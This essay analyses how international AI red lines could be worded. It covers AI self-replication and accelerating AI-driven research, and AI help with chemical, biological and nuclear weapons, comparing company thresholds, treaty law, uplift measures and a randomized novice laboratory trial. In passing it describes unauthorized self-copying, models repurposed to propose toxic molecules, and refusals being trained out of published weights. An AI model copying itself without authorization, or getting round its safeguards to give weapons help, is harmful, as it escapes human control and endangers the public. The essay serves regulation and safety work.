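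OpenAI and Anthropic both define a dangerous level by the speed of research. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained twofold acceleration. OpenAI's Critical level is reached when research runs at five times the pace of 2024 for several months. At that pace, a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, would take about four weeks. A model also reaches the Critical level if it amounts to a "superhuman research scientist agent", whatever the measured pace.

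The two thresholds are far apart. OpenAI's example implies that a model generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. If both companies measured from that pace, Anthropic's threshold would correspond to a generation every 10 weeks and OpenAI's to one every 4 weeks. A company that sustained a generation every 8 weeks would be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's.

Both definitions are also open to dispute. A company decides what to call a new generation, and it could release smaller updates more often. The terms "sustained" and "several months" are imprecise. Research might also speed up because a company bought more chips or hired more people, so someone has to estimate how much of the speedup AI caused.

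METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's pace doubled in a year, with about 80% of the speed-up due to AI. If the threshold counts all acceleration, Anthropic was roughly at the line. If it counts only AI's share, the figure is about 1.8 and Anthropic was below it. But AI was already helping a year earlier, so a comparison with research done entirely without AI would give a higher number, which could change whether Anthropic had reached the threshold even if everyone accepted METR's data.

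### What "leading" research means

In September 2026, before METR finished, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It also said it had not seen a sustained twofold acceleration.

The two statements are compatible because one is about the share of work AI does and the other is about the speed of research. Suppose a research project is a fixed list of tasks done one after another. If AI completes a share *s* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the project goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. At 26%, it goes only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace, and 80% to reach OpenAI's factor of five.

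In real research, the figure could be off in either direction. Claude also speeds up work that people lead, which would raise the figure. But researchers may give Claude experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, which would increase its share without bringing the next model any closer. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who was leading, so another company could apply the same definition and get quite a different percentage.

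A treaty could still use such figures. They are easier to collect than an estimate of what progress would have been without AI, and a jump from under 1% to 26% in half a year is a good reason to look more closely, even if the ratings are rough. A rule might require companies to report the share every three months and admit outside examiners if it rises above a certain level. The share would be a poor basis for a ban, because a company near the limit could have its staff sign off on more of the work and call it human-led.

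### One red line or two

Drafters can separate replication from self-improvement without leaving a gap if the replication clause counts new systems of similar or greater ability as copies, as IDAIS did. This wording covers a system that trains a better version of itself and starts it running, which is both replication and self-improvement. Without it, a developer might find a gap between the two sets of definitions, which is an argument for keeping the lines together.

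The argument for separating self-replication from self-improvement is stronger than the argument for combining them, because authorization affects the danger of each differently. When an AI system copies itself onto other computers, the lack of permission is most of what makes it dangerous. A copy is usually harmless if its operator wanted it and can switch off the machine it runs on. Dangerous self-improvement, however, is likely to have been approved. If AI research accelerates beyond anyone's ability to check it, the cause will probably be a company whose managers approved every training run because their competitors were doing the same. The Global Call's wording would allow this, since a manager's approval is explicit human authorization.

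The two halves also need different evidence. A single log file can prove that a system made an unauthorized copy, while detecting acceleration requires months of records from across a company, which has commercial reasons to keep them private. If both halves stayed in one article, the dispute over "significantly" could delay a rule on copying that most governments would find easy to accept.

Under a separate red line on self-improvement, authorization would have to come from someone other than the people the line restrains. For example, if AI progress exceeded an agreed pace, a company might need an outside regulator's permission before letting AI systems run the research for its next model. This would still require a measure of pace that rival states accept, but it would establish whose authorization counts, which the present wording leaves to whoever is in charge of the system.

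## AI help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

Unlike self-replication, weapons of mass destruction are not new to international law. Nearly every state has joined the two treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and both also ban some kinds of help in making them. Part of the Global Call's red line on these weapons is therefore already law. The unsettled part concerns general-purpose AI models, which companies release for other purposes but someone might use to make a weapon.

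### What existing treaties cover

The Biological Weapons Convention (in force since 1975) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (since 1997) define weapons mainly by purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to make people ill. Chlorine is legal in a waterworks, but in an artillery shell it is a chemical weapon.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which mostly determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. An unlisted poison is still a chemical weapon if someone makes it to kill people. The ban therefore already covers a new nerve agent that an AI system helped to design.

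The chemical treaty forbids states to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what it prohibits. The biological treaty's ban on assistance mentions only help to states and international organizations, so help to a lone terrorist falls under other rules. The biological treaty separately requires each member to prevent anyone on its territory from developing biological weapons, and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution bars states from supporting private groups that seek weapons of mass destruction.

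If a government laboratory asks an AI system to design a nerve agent for use in war, the government has broken the chemical treaty, just as it would have if the laboratory had used a library. If a company adapts a model for a group that it knows is making such a weapon, the company is assisting a prohibited activity. If a company sells a chatbot to the public and a stranger gets useful advice on a weapon from it, the company has helped in the ordinary sense, but without knowing that this customer existed. Neither treaty defines "assist", and lawyers usually require some knowledge of the wrongdoing, which is one reason publishers of chemistry textbooks aren't prosecuted.

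In the borderline case, a company's own tests show that its model gives novices substantial help with weapons, and the company then publishes the weights for anyone to download. It knows that some user may well misuse the model, but it doesn't know which one and doesn't want anyone to. Lawyers could disagree about whether the company is assisting anyone.

The purpose test also treats identical designs differently. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, mentions a 2022 study in which researchers altered a commercial drug-discovery model. The model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, some of them related to known chemical warfare agents. The researchers wanted to warn people about misuse and made none of the molecules, so they were not developing a weapon. Someone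 with hostile intentions could have produced the same list as part of developing one. A court could distinguish the two cases by purpose, but a test of the model couldn't, because the model would do the same thing in both.

Nuclear weapons don't fit this pattern. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their weapons and forbids them to help other states acquire any. The Global Call's wording makes no such distinction, so it would stop the United States from using an AI system to design its own warheads. No nuclear-armed state is likely to accept that. Drafters could make the nuclear part prohibit only help to terrorists and to states that have promised not to acquire these weapons.

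The Global Call for AI Red Lines and IDAIS both refer to AI systems that "violate" the two weapons conventions, but those conventions bind only states.

### Comparing the wordings for AI

The broad proposals and the AI companies' safety policies describe the forbidden help quite differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for new ones (CB-2). The table also includes OpenAI's High and Critical levels, as published in April 2025.

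| Wording | Who gets the help | With what | How much help | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Anyone | Developing weapons of mass destruction | Any that "facilitate[s]" it | Not stated |
| IDAIS | "Actors" | Designing weapons of mass destruction | Enough to "substantially increase" their ability | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Making or obtaining a chemical or biological weapon, and using it | Enough to "significantly help" | Not stated |
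| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | The whole process for a new weapon, from design to use | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | People with basic relevant training | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | "Meaningful" help that enables them to do it | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or carrying out the whole production process without people | Enough to make it possible | Not stated |

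"Facilitate" covers any amount of help. A search engine that finds a relevant article facilitates the development of a weapon, and so does a translation program that makes the article readable.

The IDAIS scientists' red line sets an imprecise minimum and covers only design. A known nerve agent or virus doesn't need to be designed, and the difficulty is in producing it. Read literally, the red line would allow a model to guide a beginner through producing one. The scientists surely didn't intend this, and adding "make or acquire" would fix it.

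Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is the most specific of these texts, largely because of its footnotes. A well-resourced team has, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The specialists the model would replace number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. These details specify who gets the help and what the harm is, but someone still has to judge whether a model can "functionally substitute" for a specialist. Anthropic also says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed its thresholds.

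The comparison in the last column can affect whether a model crosses the red line as much as the amount of help does. If a regulator compares each model only with the previous one, five successive models could each raise a novice's chance of success by 20%. No single increase would look alarming, but together they would multiply the chance by 1.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 2.5. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as 2021 or 2023, captures the total increase.

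Anthropic instead used a moving baseline in its launch post for Claude Fable 5, describing the danger as information or advice that malicious users couldn't have got from other sources. If those sources include other companies' models, two companies that release equally dangerous models in the same week could each argue that its own model adds no danger.

Company thresholds also change. An earlier Anthropic threshold covered radiological and nuclear weapons, but the current one names only chemical and biological weapons. The Global Call's organizers acknowledge that the companies' definitions would need to be "harmonized and strengthened" before they could serve as shared red lines.

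### What uplift means

Most of these wordings are attempts to limit uplift. Suppose that a person's chance of completing a harmful task is *p*<sub>0</sub> without the AI system and *p*<sub>1</sub> with it. Uplift can then be either of two numbers:

> difference = *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>
>
> ratio = *p*<sub>1</sub> ÷ *p*<sub>0</sub>

The two can rank the same cases in opposite orders, as these invented figures show:

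| User | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 percentage points | 10 |
| Expert | 40% | 60% | 20 percentage points | 1.5 |

A treaty that banned twofold uplift would forbid the help to the novice and allow the help to the expert, while one that banned an increase of ten percentage points would do the reverse. The ratio works especially poorly for experts, because someone who already succeeds 60% of the time can't get a ratio above 1.67 even if AI raises their success rate to 100%. For a weapon that nobody could make without AI, *p*<sub>0</sub> is zero and the ratio is undefined.

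The difference is closer to what people fear, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the expected number of extra successes. If 2,000 novices tried, the help in the table would lead to 18 more weapons, and if 20 experts tried, it would lead to 4. But nobody knows how many people would try, and the number might rise once people heard that AI made the work easier.

Neither number has a value until the drafters have settled at least five things:

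- Whose success counts. Anthropic judged that its Sonnet 5 model gave limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop these weapons, but was uncertain how far it might speed up people with existing expertise.
- Which weapon. A model might help a great deal with a poison and hardly at all with a virus.
- Which step. Help with planning doesn't raise the chance of success much if the person is going to fail in the laboratory.
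- What the person has without the system. It could be a library, the internet, an older AI model or an expert friend.
- Whether the safeguards are on.

### One model under several wordings

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and was available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the tests of both and the company's judgment on each of its thresholds. Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

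These statements are consistent, because an experienced team might work much faster with the model and still be unable to finish without a leading specialist. In one tabletop exercise, teams of generalist biologists who used Mythos 5 reportedly outperformed teams of specialists. That seems close to replacing scarce expertise, but the exercise tested only planning, and the threshold covers the whole process.

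The same findings lead to different verdicts under the other wordings:

| Rule | Mythos 5, without the safeguards | Fable 5, with them |
|---|---|---|
| No deploying systems that "facilitate" these weapons | Crossed | Borderline |
| No system that "substantially increase[s]" the ability to design them | Probably crossed | Probably not crossed, if the safeguards work |
| CB-1 (known weapons) | Treated as crossed | Treated as crossed, because the weights are the same |
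| CB-2 (new weapons) | Not crossed, in Anthropic's judgment | Not crossed |

Three months later, Anthropic reached the same two verdicts on Mythos 5.1, again with "some uncertainty" about the second.

The timing of a change to the CB-2 threshold shows why a treaty shouldn't let developers word the thresholds themselves. The policy's changelog dates version 3.3 to 26 May 2026, two weeks before the verdict on Mythos 5. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the previous text focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new text requires that the model could stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification. It may have been one, and the verdict might have been the same under the old text. But a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers looks closer to the old threshold than to the new one.

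These verdicts also bear on Oliver Habryka's complaint in 2025 that AI systems had arguably already crossed the Global Call's weapons line. If "facilitate" means any help at all, he was right, but a rule with that meaning would also ban search engines. If it means meaningfully more help than the internet provides, the answer depends on who gets it. Anthropic's statement suggests that at least one deployed system has crossed the line for well-resourced groups, although only vetted partners could use that system. The evidence for novices is much weaker. The organizers' own FAQ cites companies that rate the biological risk of their newest models as medium to high, so the organizers can hardly claim that the line is far off.

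A prohibition can still be useful after someone has breached it. States had large stocks of chemical weapons when they agreed to ban them, and inspectors have since overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes. But those states knew which weapons they would have to destroy, whereas a government that signed the Global Call as worded wouldn't know whether it had to withdraw Mythos 5, Fable 5 or every large language model.

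### A laboratory trial with novices

The best public measurement of uplift in a laboratory comes from a randomized trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked with a harmless stand-in virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and the internet but no teacher or written instructions. A random half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

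The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

If a treaty banned models that at least double a novice's chance of success, the trial would not show whether these models comply. The ratio is well below 2, but the interval includes 2, so the verdict would depend on which side had the burden of proof.

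The same trial gives a clear answer if the limit is on the difference in success rates, but not if it is on their ratio. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, and a standard calculation puts the largest plausible increase at about 7 points. The models would therefore pass a test that banned an increase of 10 points or more.

The ratio is so uncertain because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a near doubling of the success rate.

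After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the combined results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42 on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 on the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35). Assuming the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true factor is above 2 is about 13% for a typical task and about 7% for the core sequence. A regulator might reasonably act on those odds, but a government that wanted to keep its companies' models on sale could point out that the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

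A treaty that used the figure for a single task would also need a rule for combining tasks. If AI multiplied the chance of success on each of three independent steps by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 1.42<sup>3</sup>, or about 2.9. The model would be within a twofold limit on each step but over that limit for the whole process. The estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence suggests that uplift didn't multiply like this in the trial, but it could for another weapon.

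A larger trial would help, but it would be expensive and slow. Suppose that novices succeed 6.6% of the time without AI and that a model's true uplift is 1.4. To have an 80% chance of showing that the uplift is below 2, with the usual 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model that exactly doubles success, researchers would need roughly 1,200 people in each group. That is about 15 times the size of this trial, and developers would release several new models before the larger one finished.

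The trial did find signs of a benefit. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), though this difference could be due to chance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and statistically significant. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Under a treaty that counted progress instead of completed work, the same data would be more likely to count as uplift, even though partial progress doesn't produce a weapon.

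### Why written tests give higher numbers

AI models do much better on written questions. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered about 44% of the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that come up in virology laboratories. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial could use o3, but it didn't give them the expertise of a virologist.

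Developers' own trials have also mostly measured written work. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a trial in which small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans by people who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and plans by people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The ratio is about 2.5, which is above a twofold limit. Opus 4 was also among the models in the laboratory trial, where the ratio was 0.79. The two ratios measure different things, because a plan's score isn't its chance of success. A plan that earns 63% of the marks may never succeed if the missing part is essential.

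Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts write the test questions in technical language, and a novice doesn't know how to ask such questions or recognize wrong answers. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching someone, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

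Participants may also have used the models badly, since two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture. More practice might have helped, although in the cell-growing task the heaviest users did no better than the others. By the end of the trial, the AI group thought AI was less helpful than they had in the second week, while the internet group increasingly believed it would have helped them.

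The trial could also overstate the danger, because it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it split the work into separate tasks. Even the nine people who completed the core tasks had not shown that they could carry out a whole project. The trial could instead understate the danger, because its models date from mid-2025. As of October 2026, nobody seemed to have published a randomized laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so no comparable public test supports Anthropic's June statement about Mythos 5. That statement also concerns well-resourced groups, whereas the trial studied students.

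A treaty could require written tests or laboratory trials. Written tests are cheap and quick, but they probably overstate what a novice could do. Laboratory trials more closely resemble the work of making a weapon, but they take months and may be inconclusive. Neither can safely test whether novices could make a real weapon, because a trial in which they tried would be a crime.

### The OPCW's work on misuse

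The OPCW report, which the Global Call's organizers see as a possible basis for a red line, is the work of a temporary group of 15 experts from 14 countries. They recommend that the organization draw up a list of indicators of misuse, meaning signs that someone may be using AI to make a chemical weapon, and give four examples:

- Someone acquires or makes dangerous chemicals without a legitimate context.
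- Someone sends unusual patterns of queries to software that plans chemical production.
- Someone hides their identity while making sensitive queries.
- Someone rapidly develops new chemical ingredients.

The indicators describe users' behaviour, so they suit a treaty that defines weapons by purpose. A university chemist and a poisoner might type the same question, and only their circumstances would distinguish them. But an indicator can't be used to classify a model, and none of the group's 16 recommendations proposes a capability threshold. The OPCW also counts accidents and ignorance as possible misuse, which is broader than the convention's prohibition, since a student who makes something toxic by mistake hasn't developed a chemical weapon.

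The group's advice on suppliers is more useful for drafting a duty. The group recommends that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical production, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without being vetted. It also discusses measures these companies could take, such as verifying users' identities, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release.

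A filter that blocked the chemicals on the convention's lists would be easy to define but would miss many dangerous ones. According to the OPCW, thousands of chemicals closely related to known warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. The filter would also hinder legitimate users, including people who work on antidotes.

The report gives a reason to expect results like those of the laboratory trial to become outdated. Some laboratories already run experiments automatically for customers who send instructions over the internet. A user could in principle design a molecule with AI and have such a laboratory make it, without handling chemicals or buying equipment. The lack of hands-on skill that held back the novices in Massachusetts would then matter less. Inspectors who look for suspicious purchases would also see only part of the activity.

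### Safeguards or a ban on the ability

Governments could address AI help with weapons by building on the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. At a review conference, members of the chemical convention could agree that "assist" includes knowingly supplying an AI system for a weapons project, and they could decide whether publishing a model's weights after a worrying test result counts as assistance. This approach would keep the definition of a weapon that states already accept, and their existing criminal laws. It would be harder to enforce for biological weapons because the biological convention has no inspectors. Like other bans on use, it would take effect only after someone had misused a model.

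A capability prohibition would apply before release, but it would need an agreed measure of uplift. The laboratory trial shows how hard it is to measure uplift clearly, even with 153 people over eight weeks. The prohibition would also remove useful tools, since much of the knowledge that helps someone make a virus also helps others make vaccines.

The companies' policies mostly take a third approach, allowing the ability but requiring safeguards. At both of its thresholds, Anthropic promises to maintain filters, control who may bypass them, keep trying to break them, and maintain security against theft. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company makes this promise whatever its competitors do. Anthropic also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry but does not commit to meeting it alone. That standard requires a developer to argue convincingly that small groups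 will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, which again leaves the permitted amount of help undefined.

A treaty clause that combined the existing conventions with a duty of this kind might read:

> No one shall use an AI system, or knowingly provide one, to help anyone develop, make, acquire or use a biological or chemical weapon as the two Conventions define it. Before releasing an AI system that scores above an agreed level on an agreed test of relevant knowledge, a developer shall show that its safeguards meet an agreed standard, and shall maintain them for as long as the system is available.

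The first sentence prohibits a use of AI and can be applied without measuring the AI. It allows the 2022 drug-discovery experiment and forbids a company from adapting a model for a weapons group. The second sentence covers Fable 5 and, as written, would probably stop Anthropic from giving partners a version without the biological safeguards. States would have to add an exception to let vetted vaccine researchers use such a version.

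The threshold in the second sentence can be crude, because a written test that exaggerates a model's danger would lead to unnecessary filters rather than a ban. Anthropic admits that Fable 5's safeguards sometimes block harmless requests, but governments are more likely to accept that than losing the model.

To apply the standard for safeguards, testers need to know which answers are forbidden. They can then measure how long a skilled team needs to get one out of a model. But a list of these answers detailed enough for a test would be a manual for making weapons, so a technical body would have to keep it secret, and most states would be agreeing to a standard they couldn't read. The chemical treaty can publish its lists because the name of a poison doesn't explain how to make it. The problem would be worse for nuclear weapons, since much of the relevant knowledge is classified and rival governments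 would not show it to each other.

The other problem is published weights, because users can train the refusals out of a model they have downloaded. The duty would therefore effectively ban companies such as Alibaba from publishing the weights of any model above the trigger. The level of the trigger would matter a great deal to these companies, even though it is only a score on a written test.

People who want a strict red line could object that this clause allows dangerous models to exist, and that a thief or a dishonest employee might get around the safeguards. For known weapons, that risk may be acceptable, because an attacker still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. The risk is much harder to accept for a model that could replace one of the few hundred people able to design something worse than COVID-19, since a single failure might kill millions. A ban on releasing such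 a model in any form would be reasonable. But the only detailed description of that ability is Anthropic's, and in June and September the company was unsure whether its own model had it.
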